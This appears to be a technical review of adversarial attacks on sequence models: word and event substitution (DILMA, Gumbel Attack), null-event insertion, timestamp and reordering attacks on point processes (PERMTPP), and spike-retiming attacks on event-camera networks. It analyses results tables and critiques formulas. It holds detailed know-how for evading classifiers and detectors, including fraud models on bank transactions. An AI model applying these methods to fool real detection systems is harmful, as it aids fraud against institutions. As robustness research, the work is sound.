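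The distance term seems to matter little. Setting its weight, β, to zero lowered DILMA's normalised accuracy drop from 0.60 to 0.57 on transactions labelled by age and from 0.46 to 0.45 on those labelled by gender. The attack scored higher without the term on two of the four text datasets.

### Results on transactions, health records and text

The 2020 tests of DILMA used GRUs as targets and CNNs as substitutes. The table gives the normalised accuracy drop before and after adversarial training with 5,000 altered sequences. This measure divides each success by its number of edits. The last two columns give the probability that a separate detector scores a random altered sequence as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

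| Data | HotFlip | SamplingFool | DILMA with sampling | Detector on HotFlip | Detector on DILMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, age | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Transactions, gender | 0.97 → 0.10 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Health records | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| News headlines | 0.78 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
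| Questions | 0.75 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.84 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.62 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

HotFlip was the strongest attack on six of the seven datasets before adversarial training, and DILMA with sampling was the strongest on six afterwards. HotFlip often inserts the same few words, such as "fear" and "origin" in the questions, and a model can learn to ignore them, while DILMA's replacements vary more.

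However, the average number of edits was the same before and after adversarial training. This suggests that the attacks were not adapted to the retrained model, since they work through a substitute that did not change. DILMA's existing sequences still worked, but HotFlip might have recovered with an updated substitute.

Fursov and colleagues' description of the detector as only slightly better than guessing on DILMA and SamplingFool is roughly true for transactions labelled by age, but not for those labelled by gender. On health records, the detector caught DILMA almost perfectly. SamplingFool was hard to detect there (0.52), but it hardly ever changed a prediction. The target's 99% accuracy on these records means little, because only 1.5% of them are fraudulent and a model that never reports fraud would be right 98.5% of the time.

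Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, tested DILMA on RoBERTa, a larger pretrained transformer, with an LSTM as the substitute. On the SST-2 film reviews, DILMA lowered accuracy from 94% to 53%, while the best rival attack lowered it to 77%. On requests to a dialogue system, accuracy fell from 89% to 57%, against 70% for the best rival. After adversarial training, DILMA still led on both datasets, but rival attacks had higher normalised accuracy drops on news headlines and another set of film reviews.

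The detector results reversed in this test, with HotFlip's sequences harder to detect than DILMA's on three of the four datasets. HotFlip's detection scores were between 0.43 and 0.59, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 on the text datasets in 2020. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) notes that ordinary training usually produces a weak detector because it does not include attacks of many different strengths. A low detection score may therefore be due more to a poor detector than to a well-hidden attack.

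Some of DILMA's changes also change the correct label. One turned "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which a reader could fairly take as praise. To check for this, Fursov and colleagues altered 200 SST-2 reviews with each of five attacks and showed each result to five crowd workers. The majority's answer matched the original label for 70% of DILMA's sentences and 72% of HotFlip's. They don't report the workers' accuracy on unaltered reviews. HotFlip had barely affected RoBERTa, so part of the 28% disagreement on its sentences may come from short reviews that are hard to judge even unaltered.

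### The Gumbel Attack

Yang and colleagues train two networks before the attack. The first outputs a probability for each position, and the second outputs a probability for each possible replacement at each position. The attacker then takes the k most probable positions and puts the most probable replacement in each.

To train the position network, they softly blank out events. Each event's embedding becomes

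(1 − u) · (original event) + u · (padding symbol)

where u is a share between 0 and 1 from a Gumbel-softmax draw, and the padding symbol stands for an empty position. Training raises the probability that the blanked sequence changes the target's prediction. With the positions chosen, the replacement network learns in the same way, using weighted mixtures of real events in place of the padding.

After training, the attack needs no evaluations of the target model. Greedy Attack, from the same paper, would need about 86 + 2 × 187 = 460 evaluations to replace two of a bank client's 86 transactions when there are 187 possible codes. But training the two networks requires the target's gradients, as Yang and colleagues state in their 2018 version, unless the attacker uses a greedy training objective. An attacker could also train them on a substitute for the target model.

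The saving comes with a weaker attack. With two replaced words per film review, the Gumbel Attack lowered a CNN's accuracy by 25 percentage points, while Greedy Attack lowered it by 75. One possible reason is that the position network learns where removing an event matters most, which may not be where replacing one matters most. Removing Document Verification from Tom's trace might have little effect, while replacing it with a second Initial Review changes the prediction. The replacement network also chooses the event for each position independently, so it can miss pairs of replacements that work only in combination.

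Reviews altered by the Gumbel Attack remained fairly readable. In a sample of 200 on which the attack had succeeded, crowd workers matched the original label for 83.3% of the unaltered reviews and 75.8% of the altered ones. For news articles with ten altered characters, the figures were 93.3% and 91.2%. The number of changes, k, is fixed before training, so the attack makes all k changes even when one would be enough.

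### Null events and a variable number of insertions

Inserting events changes the length of a sequence, but these generators output a fixed number of positions. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, note that fixed-size inputs are much easier to attack than variable-length ones. If a null event marks each empty position, the generator can insert an event by replacing a null event with a real one.

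With one empty slot after each activity, Tom's trace becomes

E ∅ I ∅ D ∅ C ∅

The generator can leave each slot empty (null) or fill it with a real activity. If it puts a second Credit Check in the last slot and leaves the others empty, removing the nulls gives E I D C C. The same eight positions can represent zero to four insertions. They can also represent deletions if the generator is allowed to change original activities to null. For a bank client, all slots would go at the end of the history. Each filled slot also needs a timestamp. For the slot between Initial Review and Document Verification, the timestamp must fall between 23:25 and 23:35.

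The target model receives the trace without nulls, but the gradient calculation has to keep these empty slots. If it dropped them, the search would have no gradient to show whether filling one would help. The gradient is therefore computed on a longer sequence than the one the attacker will submit.

A toy recurrent model shows how much this can matter. At each position, it halves its hidden state and adds a number that represents the event, or 0 for a null. In the real trace, two events follow Initial Review, so a quarter of its number remains in the final state. With the nulls, five positions follow it, and only 1/32 remains. The gradient therefore understates, by a factor of eight, the effect of changing Initial Review. For the final Credit Check, which has only one null after it, the factor is two. This biases the search towards changes near the end of the trace.

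Giving the null an embedding of zero does not solve this, because the model still updates its state at every null. The attacker can instead make the update depend on the null's share n at that position:

h_new = n · h + (1 − n) · Update(h, y)

where y is the numerical form of the real event that might fill the slot. When n is 1, the hidden state stays the same, as if the slot did not exist, and Initial Review again contributes a quarter of its value. The gradient with respect to n is still informative, because it compares skipping the slot with processing a real event there.

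Other models need different corrections for nulls. A CNN that responds to Initial Review followed directly by Document Verification will miss the pair if a null stands between them. A transformer can ignore nulls in its attention, but if it encodes positions, it also has to renumber those after each null. A model that only counts events just has to leave nulls out of the count. Partly filled slots can still mislead the search in all of these models, so the attacker has to remove the nulls and test the finished sequence.

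## Reordering events and adding noise to their timestamps

DILMA and the Gumbel Attack change which events a sequence contains. An attacker can also keep the events but change their timestamps and order. The usual targets are point process models, which predict the time of the next event and often its mark.

### Attacks on event times alone

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process* (Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler, 2022) tested eight attacks on neural point processes without marks. Both target models use a recurrent network that processes the gaps between events. In the exponential model, the intensity can only rise or fall exponentially until the next event. In the flexible model, a second network computes the total intensity since the last event, and the derivative of that total gives the intensity at any moment.

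The experiments used 100,000 simulated event times from each of three processes: a Hawkes process, a Poisson process whose rate changes over time regardless of past events, and a self-correcting process, in which each event makes further events less likely. They also used crimes reported to the Chicago police. The budget was 0.1 throughout.

| Attack | What it does to the input |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Moves every value by 0.1 along the sign of its slope |
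| Iterative FGSM | Takes ten steps of 0.01 |
| PGD | Takes the same ten steps from a random starting point |
| Momentum FGSM | Takes ten steps, each partly following the earlier directions |
| R+FGSM | Takes a small random step, then an FGSM step with the rest of the budget |
| Saliency map | Moves only the two events with the largest and smallest slopes |
| Gradient descent | Drops the first event, inserts one at a random time and moves it along its slope |
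| Time manipulation | Drops the first event and inserts one at a random time |

An attacker can manipulate event times without access to any model. Khorshidi and colleagues point out that in crime forecasting, someone could do this by reporting a crime that never happened.

Two of the printed formulas look wrong. The saliency-map formula moves one event in the direction that raises the loss and the other in the direction that lowers it, so one of the two moves works against the attack. The PGD formula keeps each altered value within 0.1 of itself, which restricts nothing, so after a random start up to 0.1 away, ten steps could take a value 0.2 from the original. Iterative FGSM was still the strongest white-box attack overall, although it cannot move a value by more than 0.1.

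For the black-box tests, Khorshidi and colleagues computed attacks on larger networks of the same design as the target. One-step attacks carried over to the target better than repeated ones, but against the exponential model, a one-step attack was effective only with access to the target itself. Mean absolute error was the least informative of their measures of an attack's effect.

They then fitted an ordinary Hawkes process to the altered times. In their version, α is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. If α is 1 or more, the expected number of events per unit of time keeps growing. The fitted α was 0.87 for the original test data and 1.00 after the attacks that shift all events. Khorshidi's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness*, describes this as pushing the process from a stable regime into an explosive one.

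That reading is doubtful, since a value of 1.00 lies on the boundary. The 2022 paper also uses a different ratio, α divided by the decay rate β, which fell from 0.96 to 0.77 in the paper's own table. The fits also look unreliable. The estimated background rate for unaltered test data is 0.013 events per unit of time, but the simulation used 0.2.

In the same table, Khorshidi and colleagues report the β of a Hawkes process fitted to the events that the flexible model predicted. It was 0.84 without an attack and between 0.74 and 0.82 under every gradient-based attack, but time manipulation raised it to 5.35. By this measure, a random fake event surprisingly distorted the predictions far more than any shift computed from gradients.

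### Choosing the order before the noise

Chakraborty and colleagues describe PERMTPP, their 2025 attack, as the first they know of on marked temporal point processes. They do not cite the 2022 attacks. Their claim could be true for processes with marks, but not for point processes in general.

PERMTPP looks for an altered history H′ under which the attacker's model gives a low likelihood to the original events. It minimises

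L = Σᵢ [ log λ(tᵢ | H′(tᵢ)) + log m(cᵢ | H′(tᵢ)) − ∫ λ(τ | H′(τ)) dτ ]

where tᵢ and cᵢ are the original time and mark of event i. The integral runs from the altered time of the previous event, t′ᵢ₋₁, to tᵢ. If the attack delays the previous event beyond tᵢ, the integral runs backwards and raises the likelihood instead of lowering it, so the formula makes sense only for moderate delays.

The obvious approach is to add noise to the timestamps and then sort them. But the gradient cannot show what would happen if one event passed another, and a limit on the noise does not limit the distance between the two sequences. PERMTPP therefore first picks an order π and then adds noise that has to fit it:

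t_π(i) + εᵢ < t_π(i+1) + εᵢ₊₁

Here π(i) is the original event that comes in position i after reordering, and εᵢ is the noise added to its timestamp. Once π is fixed, these conditions are linear in the noise and easy to handle.

Suppose Initial Review happens at time 3 and Document Verification at time 4. Swapping them puts the times in the order 4, 3, so the noise must shift the two events by a combined total of more than 1 to make the times increase again. Adding −0.75 to Document Verification and +0.75 to Initial Review moves them to 3.25 and 3.75. Noise of −1 and +1 moves them to 3 and 4, which are the original timestamps with the marks exchanged. When events consist only of a time and a mark, reordering them is therefore the same as moving marks between timestamps.

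### Sinkhorn normalisation

A reordering of n events can be written as a permutation matrix, an n by n table with a single one in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The position of the one in row i shows which original event comes in place i. To search with gradients, PERMTPP replaces this table with a soft permutation, whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one.

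The target or substitute model produces a summary hᵢ of the sequence up to each event i, and a small network g scores every pair of summaries, S[i, j] = g(hᵢ, hⱼ). A high score favours putting event j in place i. Taking exp(S/τ), where τ is the temperature, makes the scores positive. Sinkhorn normalisation then divides every row by its sum and every column by its sum, and repeats both steps a fixed number of times because normalising the columns changes the row sums.

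| | First row | Second row | Row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| After one round | 0.333, 0.600 | 0.667, 0.400 | 0.933, 1.067 |
| After two rounds | 0.364, 0.632 | 0.636, 0.368 | 0.995, 1.005 |
| Limit | 0.366, 0.634 | 0.634, 0.366 | 1, 1 |

Stopping early can change the order of events. PERMTPP multiplies the matrix by the list of times, so each place gets a weighted sum of the original times. With times 3 and 4, one round gives 3.4 and 3.6, but the limit gives 3.634 and 3.366. The error also grows with the size of the timestamps. If the times were 1,003 and 1,004, a row sum of 0.933 would move the first event about 67 units earlier. An attacker can reduce this problem by measuring time from the first event or by running more rounds.

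Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*, proved what the procedure computes in the limit. Among all soft permutations P, it finds the one that maximises

Σᵢⱼ S[i, j] · P[i, j] + τ · entropy(P)

where the entropy is larger the more evenly the entries are spread. As the temperature approaches zero, the solution approaches the single best order, provided there is no tie. This is the counterpart of the softmax for orders, with the same trade-off between vanishing gradients at low temperatures and meaningless blends at high ones.

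*Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (Min and Gomes, 2026) points out that the entropy term also pulls the solution away from real orders, and that when several orders are equally good, the procedure returns a blend of them. In the example with two events, equal scores give a matrix with 0.5 in every entry, so both events land at 3.5. An attacker needs only one of the two orders to work, but the blend is neither of them. Min and Gomes instead train a model that starts from random noise and moves towards different valid orders from different starting points. *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision* (2026) keeps the Sinkhorn approach but adjusts the temperature locally according to how uncertain the assignment is.

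### Swapping two events softly

Suppose the scores favour swapping Initial Review at 3 and Document Verification at 4. Each event scores 1 for its new place and 0 for its old one. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 2.718 and 1. Dividing by the row sum of 3.718 gives weights of 0.731 for the new place and 0.269 for the old one. The columns then also sum to one, so one round of normalisation is enough.

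| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Initial Review | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Share of Document Verification | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Time after the soft swap | 3.731 | 3.269 |
| Noise | −0.300 | +0.300 |
| Time after the noise | 3.431 | 3.569 |

The first position now holds an event that is 73% Document Verification and 27% Initial Review, at time 3.731. The second position has an earlier time, 3.269, so the sequence is out of order. Adding noise of −0.3 to the first time and +0.3 to the second is enough to correct it.

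The soft swap also moves the two times closer together, from 1 apart to 0.462. Each new time is an average of the original times, so it lies between the earliest and latest of them. A soft permutation therefore compresses the timing before the noise network adds any noise.

A temperature of 0.1 removes nearly all the blending, because the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005. But the effect of either favourable score on the swap's weight shrinks from 0.098 to about 0.0002 per unit of score. The search then has almost no signal about whether undoing the swap would help.

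Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same matrix to the list of marks. This produces mixtures of marks if each mark is a one-hot vector or an embedding. If the marks were stored as whole numbers, the result would be misleading, because blending marks 1 and 17 with these weights gives 12.7, which is close to mark 13, an unrelated event.

### The noise network and the joint loss

A second network computes the noise from the softly reordered sequence. It turns each blended mark and time into an embedding, adds an encoding of the time, and applies masked self-attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. A final linear layer outputs one number per event, the noise εᵢ.

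Nothing in this network forces the noise to keep the chosen order. PERMTPP relies on a hinge penalty, which is zero while a condition holds and grows in proportion to the violation once it fails. For two neighbouring places, it is

max(0, (time in place i + εᵢ) − (time in place i+1 + εᵢ₊₁))

In the example, the penalty is 3.731 − 3.269 = 0.462 without noise and zero with noise of −0.3 and +0.3. A similar penalty applies if the first event moves to a negative time. Since these penalties only discourage violations, the attack can still produce some if they lower the likelihood enough.

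The two networks train together on all sequences, with the attacker's model fixed. They minimise the sum of

L + ρ_D · Dist(H, H′) + ρ_AB · (hinge penalties)

where ρ_D and ρ_AB set the weights of the distance and the order. The attack is therefore a trained generator, and a new sequence takes one pass through each network. Chakraborty and colleagues list low inference times among its advantages but report no running times. The score matrix has one entry for every pair of events, which means 250,000 entries for a sequence of 500.

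Two parts of this loss work against each other. The distance includes the probability, according to the attacker's model, that the mark differs from the original one. The likelihood term rewards a low probability m of the original mark, while the distance term rewards a high one. Together they contribute

log m + k(1 − m)

for each event, where k is the combined weight of the mark term. If k is 3, lowering m from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.38, so a gradient step leaves a confident correct prediction alone. Only below one third does the gradient push m down further. With k below 1, the conflict disappears. Chakraborty and colleagues do not discuss it, although a distance term that compared the marks themselves would avoid it.

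### Later events in an altered history

The noise network uses only earlier positions in the sequence, but the soft permutation can move an event from any position to any other, such as from fortieth to second. The attacker therefore needs the whole sequence, including events that occur after the model would have made its early predictions. This suits someone who alters stored records before a model processes them, but not a bank client or anyone else who has to act while events are still arriving.

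Reordering also complicates the scoring. Suppose a model has learned that a process alternates strictly between Initial Review and Document Verification. Swapping the two events in each pair produces another alternating sequence, one step out of phase. The model can correctly predict each next event in the altered sequence and still score close to zero, because the scoring compares its predictions with the original marks, position by position. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from such shifts and not from bad predictions, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not separate the two.

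### Gumbel-Sinkhorn without Gumbel noise

Chakraborty and colleagues name their permutation network after the Gumbel-Sinkhorn method of Mena and colleagues. That method adds random Gumbel noise G to every score in S before normalisation, which starts from exp((S + G)/τ). The printed equations of PERMTPP omit the noise and start from exp(S/τ). Read literally, they give the same soft order every time for a given sequence. With the noise, an attacker could draw many orders for the same sequence and keep the most damaging one.

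An exact draw, which noise can give for a choice among a few marks, would require a separate noise value for each of the n! possible orders. Mena and colleagues instead use one value per matrix entry, which makes the draw approximate. In the two-event example, the swap has a total score of 2 and the original order a total of 0, so the swap should have a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Adding noise to the four individual scores produces a swap 79% of the time.

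### The missing rounding step

Other methods that train with soft permutations turn them into real ones before use. At test time, Mena and colleagues can replace the soft permutation with the best one-to-one assignment. After training, *SPD* (2026), a method for reordering ranked lists, skips Sinkhorn normalisation and runs the Hungarian algorithm on the scores to find this assignment exactly. *PermLLM* (2025), which rearranges the channels of language models before removing some of their weights, also converts the soft permutation to the closest real one.

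Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe such a step. They say only that they feed the altered test sequences to the target model, so it is unclear whether the target received real events or blends. If it received blends, the published results include the effect of inputs that could never occur in an event log.

Rounding could undo the attack in the worked example. Rounding to the largest weights gives a swap, with exact times of 4 and 3. The noise of −0.3 and +0.3 was enough to reorder the blended times, but it changes these exact times to 3.7 and 3.3. Sorting then puts Initial Review (3.3) before Document Verification (3.7), which is the original order, so the entire reordering is lost to the relaxation gap.

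An attacker could instead keep the blended times, 3.431 and 3.569, and round only the marks. Document Verification would then come first, as intended, but the two events would be 0.138 apart instead of 1. Recomputing the noise after rounding would be safer than either method, because the order would be fixed and the times could still vary smoothly.

### Four datasets and one target model

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PERMTPP on four datasets. Taobao contains the actions of online shoppers, Twitter contains activity on the social network, Electricity comes from household power measurements in the United Kingdom, and Health comes from data on heart-failure patients.

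| Dataset | Sequences | Marks | Average length | Total events listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 2,000 | 17 | 51 | 0.5 million |
| Twitter | 22,000 | 3 | 41 | 2.1 million |
| Electricity | 10,000 | 5 | 300 | 60 million |
| Health | 10,000 | 5 | 500 | 60 million |

The figures are inconsistent. Multiplying the number of sequences by their average length gives about 102,000 events for Taobao, a fifth of the listed total, and about 3 million for Electricity, a twentieth of the listed total.

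The sequences in Electricity and Health are also long for a soft permutation. In 2018, Mena and colleagues trained networks to sort random numbers and tested them on lists of up to 120 numbers. Only 1% of the longest lists contained an error when the numbers were between 0 and 1, as in training, but every list of 80 or more contained one when the numbers were between 1,000 and 1,001. PERMTPP may avoid this problem because it computes its scores from the model's summaries rather than from raw numbers, but nobody has reported how well its permutation network handles sequences of 500 events.

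The target in every test was the Transformer Hawkes Process, an attention model from 2020, and the attacker used the same architecture. Researchers now compare point processes with a wider range of models. *EVIL* (2026), which uses language models to evolve short prediction programs, includes a classical Hawkes process, several neural models and a pretrained model that can handle new datasets without further training. PERMTPP's effectiveness against these models is unknown. A Hawkes process with continuous response curves should be harder to mislead by swapping two events close together in time.

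Chakraborty and colleagues adapted four rival attacks to event sequences. Two of them, PGD and MI-FGSM (the momentum version of FGSM), come from work on images. The other two, RTS-D and RTS-P, come from *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting*, in which Liu, Park and colleagues (2023) made the forecast for one time series less accurate by changing past values of a few others. Chakraborty and colleagues kept the distances between original and altered sequences within 10% of each other across attacks, but they do not report how large those distances were.

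### How much PERMTPP damaged predictions

The two tables compare PERMTPP with the strongest of the four other attacks in each test. The first table gives mark prediction accuracy in per cent, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Mark prediction accuracy | Taobao | Twitter | Electricity | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 43.70 | 60.45 | 92.95 | 63.68 |
| Best rival, black-box | 19.20 | 58.78 | 92.86 | 62.90 |
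| PERMTPP, black-box | 15.97 | 56.56 | 91.87 | 61.67 |
| Best rival, white-box | 18.43 | 58.90 | 92.78 | 62.87 |
| PERMTPP, white-box | 9.21 | 55.84 | 87.96 | 42.64 |

The second gives the mean absolute error of the predicted times, where a higher value means a stronger attack.

| Mean absolute error | Taobao | Twitter | Electricity | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.973 | 0.082 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
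| Best rival, black-box | 1.013 | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| PERMTPP, black-box | 1.383 | 0.115 | 0.053 | 0.123 |
| Best rival, white-box | 1.309 | 0.187 | 0.072 | 0.155 |
| PERMTPP, white-box | 1.350 | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.230 |

Chakraborty and colleagues write that PERMTPP came first in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but their table shows 13. It caused the lowest mark accuracy in all eight accuracy comparisons and the highest time error in five of the eight time-error comparisons. RTS-P caused larger time errors on Twitter in both settings and on Electricity in the black-box setting.

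The damage varies greatly between datasets. With full access, PERMTPP lowered mark accuracy on Taobao from 43.70% to 9.21%, not far above the 5.9% that random guessing among 17 marks would achieve. On Electricity it lowered accuracy only from 92.95% to 87.96%. One possible reason is that Electricity has the most uneven mark frequencies of the four datasets. The most common mark in a sequence is on average 65 times as frequent as the rarest, so a model can be right most of the time by favouring the common marks, whatever the order of events.

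The black-box setting was fairly easy for the attacker because the substitute model usually had the same architecture and training data as the target. The two differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights. NIST would call this gray-box. Even this small difference protected the target on Health, where accuracy fell by 21 points with full access but only 2 with the substitute. An attacker who had to guess the architecture or collect separate training data would probably do worse.

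Other attacks besides black-box PGD also improved the target's time predictions on Taobao. With full access, PGD lowered the mean absolute error even further, to 0.708, and MI-FGSM and RTS-D lowered it in both settings. This may be because all these attacks lower the likelihood, which can fall even as the time error shrinks. Suppose the next event comes after one unit of time, and the model assumes a constant intensity of 0.5. It predicts a gap of 2, so its error is 1, and the log-likelihood is log 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.19. If an attack raises the intensity to 3, the log-likelihood falls to log 3 − 3 = −1.90, but the predicted gap becomes one third and the error falls to 0.67. An attacker who wants wrong times should therefore optimise the time error directly.

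Chakraborty and colleagues do not test PERMTPP's permutation and noise separately, so the comparison also doesn't show how much each contributes to the attack's effect. They do not include an attack that tries actual swaps of neighbouring events one by one. A Taobao sequence of 51 events has only 50 such swaps, so testing them all would take little compute. Without that test, it is unclear how much the soft permutation improves on a simple search.

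### Adversarial training against PERMTPP

Chakraborty and colleagues also attacked models adversarially trained with PGD, MI-FGSM or RTS-D. The table gives mark prediction accuracy under PERMTPP, in per cent.

| Training | Taobao, no attack | Taobao, black-box | Taobao, white-box | Health, no attack | Health, black-box | Health, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.70 | 15.97 | 9.21 | 63.68 | 61.67 | 42.64 |
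| With PGD | 46.31 | 41.52 | 18.56 | 64.37 | 49.83 | 40.80 |
| With MI-FGSM | 46.53 | 41.42 | 19.94 | 64.36 | 61.65 | 53.67 |
| With RTS-D | 47.09 | 41.58 | 21.12 | 64.34 | 60.29 | 49.14 |

On Taobao, all three kinds of adversarial training restored most of the accuracy under the black-box attack. They helped much less against an attacker with full access, who still cut accuracy by more than half. On Health, training with PGD lowered accuracy under the black-box attack from 61.67% to 49.83%. The table gives a single result for each combination, so this drop could be an accident of one training run.

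Accuracy without an attack rose slightly on both datasets. The altered sequences may have acted as extra training data, which would be useful for Taobao because it has only 2,000 sequences.

On Health, time predictions recovered more fully than mark predictions. PERMTPP's white-box attack had raised the mean absolute error from 0.036 to 0.230, but after adversarial training the error reached at most 0.048. On Taobao, the white-box error stayed high, at 1.228 to 1.295, compared with 1.350 before adversarial training. PERMTPP remained the strongest attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons on retrained models. The exception was the time error on Health after training with MI-FGSM, where black-box RTS-P produced an error 0.001 higher than PERMTPP's.

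Finally, they used PERMTPP for adversarial training. The target model adjusts its parameters to raise the joint loss while the two attack networks adjust theirs to lower it. On Taobao, this gave the highest mark accuracy under attack of all the training methods. Time errors were lower than with RTS-P training in the black-box setting and about the same with full access. However, the attack in this test was also PERMTPP, so the model had trained on the kind of change it then faced.

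## Moving events in time under exact constraints

PERMTPP penalizes impossible timings but doesn't rule them out. An attack developed for event cameras enforces its timing rules exactly in every round of the search.

### Event cameras and spiking networks

Each pixel of an event camera independently emits an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a threshold since its last event. The event consists of the pixel's coordinates, a timestamp and a polarity, which is +1 if the pixel became brighter and −1 if it became darker. The pixel and polarity together form the event's mark. Most models first sort the events into a grid with a few time bins. A binary grid records whether a pixel had any event of a given polarity in each bin, and a count grid records how many.

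Researchers often pair these cameras with spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief all-or-nothing signals called spikes. Each neuron keeps a running total u:

u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + input[t]

Here s[t] is 1 if u[t] reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and τ is the fraction of the total that carries over from one step to the next. The factor (1 − s) resets the total after a spike. Suppose τ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and each event adds 0.7. Two events in consecutive bins bring the total to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the neuron fires. If the second event arrives one bin later, the total reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, and the neuron does not fire, even though the number of events is the same.

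The threshold has zero slope except at the jump, so training uses a differentiable surrogate, a smooth curve that supplies the slope in the backward pass. Attackers compute their gradients with the same curve.

### Shifting, adding and deleting camera events

Lee and Myung (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, attacked ordinary convolutional networks that classify recordings of objects. The networks' input grids depend on the exact timestamps, so PGD can shift each timestamp directly. Against a model with ten time bins, shifts of up to one bin width succeeded 95.5% of the time, but the rate fell to 90.7% when shifts of up to two and a half bin widths were allowed. Lee and Myung attribute the drop to the camera repeating its motion during a recording, so that an event moved into another bin may match what that bin already contains.

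Lee and Myung also added events by filling in null events, which start with a time of zero. The attack keeps the 1% of null events with the largest gradients, gives them random times and adjusts those times with PGD. Adding events alone succeeded 14.7% of the time, and combining it with shifts raised the success rate only from 95.5% to 95.9%. Two events cannot occur at the same pixel at the same moment, so after the search Lee and Myung separate any that coincide by the smallest possible time step. The search does not account for this correction.

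Shifts computed on the ten-bin model fooled a one-bin model in only 0.72% of cases, because the coarser grid merged the bins that the events had moved between. Dipu and colleagues describe the same kind of insensitivity in coarse detectors.

The attack in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yao, Zhao and Gu, 2024) does not change timestamps. For each event, it uses Gumbel-softmax and a straight-through estimator to choose between leaving the event unchanged, flipping its polarity, and deleting it. To make the model predict a particular wrong class, the attack can also add events at positions taken from a recording of that class.

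Yao and colleagues ran the search both with mixtures and with real events. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit recordings, mixtures fooled one network every time and real events fooled it 53% of the time. Across three datasets and two networks, the difference in success rate ranged from 13 to 47 percentage points. The two rates come from separate searches, so their difference is not exactly a relaxation gap, but it shows how much mixtures can overstate an attack's success.

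The changes were also large. Yao and colleagues count about 346,000 changed entries in recordings of hand gestures that average about 319,000 events. Without the borrowed positions, the success rate against one network on CIFAR10-DVS, which consists of recordings of photographs, fell from 72% to 8%.

### The rules of spike retiming

The timing-only attack in *Time Is All It Takes* works on a grid in which each combination of pixel and polarity has its own line of time bins. A gesture recording has 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 such lines. The attacker may move the content of a bin to another bin on the same line under three rules:

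- The content stays within the recording.
- No bin receives the content of more than one original bin.
- The moves stay within a budget, which limits the largest shift, the total shift or the number of moves.

Every line therefore keeps its total number of events, and a monitor that counts events per pixel over the whole recording would notice nothing.

On a count grid, the published algorithm moves each bin's contents as a whole, so shifting five events together counts the same as shifting one. The paper's text also describes splitting counts into single events, but a limit of one event per bin would then forbid any count above one.

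### From probabilities to a feasible schedule

For each occupied bin s, the attacker keeps one adjustable value φ[s, t] for every bin t to which its content could go. A softmax, at temperature 1 in most experiments, turns these values into probabilities π[s, t]. The expected retimed input is the average over all these possible moves:

x̃[t] = Σₛ π[s, t] · x[s]

In π, as in a soft permutation, each event's probabilities over the bins sum to one. A soft permutation also limits the total probability in each bin to one, but π does not. The attack penalises the square of any excess above one instead of normalising it away. It adds a second penalty when the expected number of moves, or the expected total shift, exceeds the budget.

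A greedy projection then turns the probabilities into an actual schedule x̂. When the budget limits the number of moves, it works as follows:

1. List every possible move to a different bin on the same line.
2. Sort the moves by probability, with shorter moves first if there is a tie.
3. Go through the list once and accept each move whose content has not moved yet and whose destination is free. A bin that still holds its original content is not free.
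4. Stop when the budget runs out, and leave everything else in place.

The model receives

x̂ + x̃ − stopgrad(x̃)

where stopgrad makes the software treat x̃ as a constant when it computes gradients. The last two terms cancel, so the model processes the feasible schedule x̂. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a gradient, so the search follows the smooth version. This is a straight-through estimator with a projection in place of a random draw.

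In each round, the search raises or lowers every φ by one, depending only on the sign of its slope, and keeps it between −10 and 10. A move therefore rises in the ranking mainly when its slope keeps the same sign from round to round. The search runs for 20 rounds if the budget limits the largest shift and 40 otherwise.

### Two events compete for one bin

The table shows one line with five time bins. Event A starts in bin 1 and event B starts in bin 4. Bin 3 is the preferred bin for both, and the budget allows two moves.

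| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities for A | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Probabilities for B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Expected input | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| After projection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

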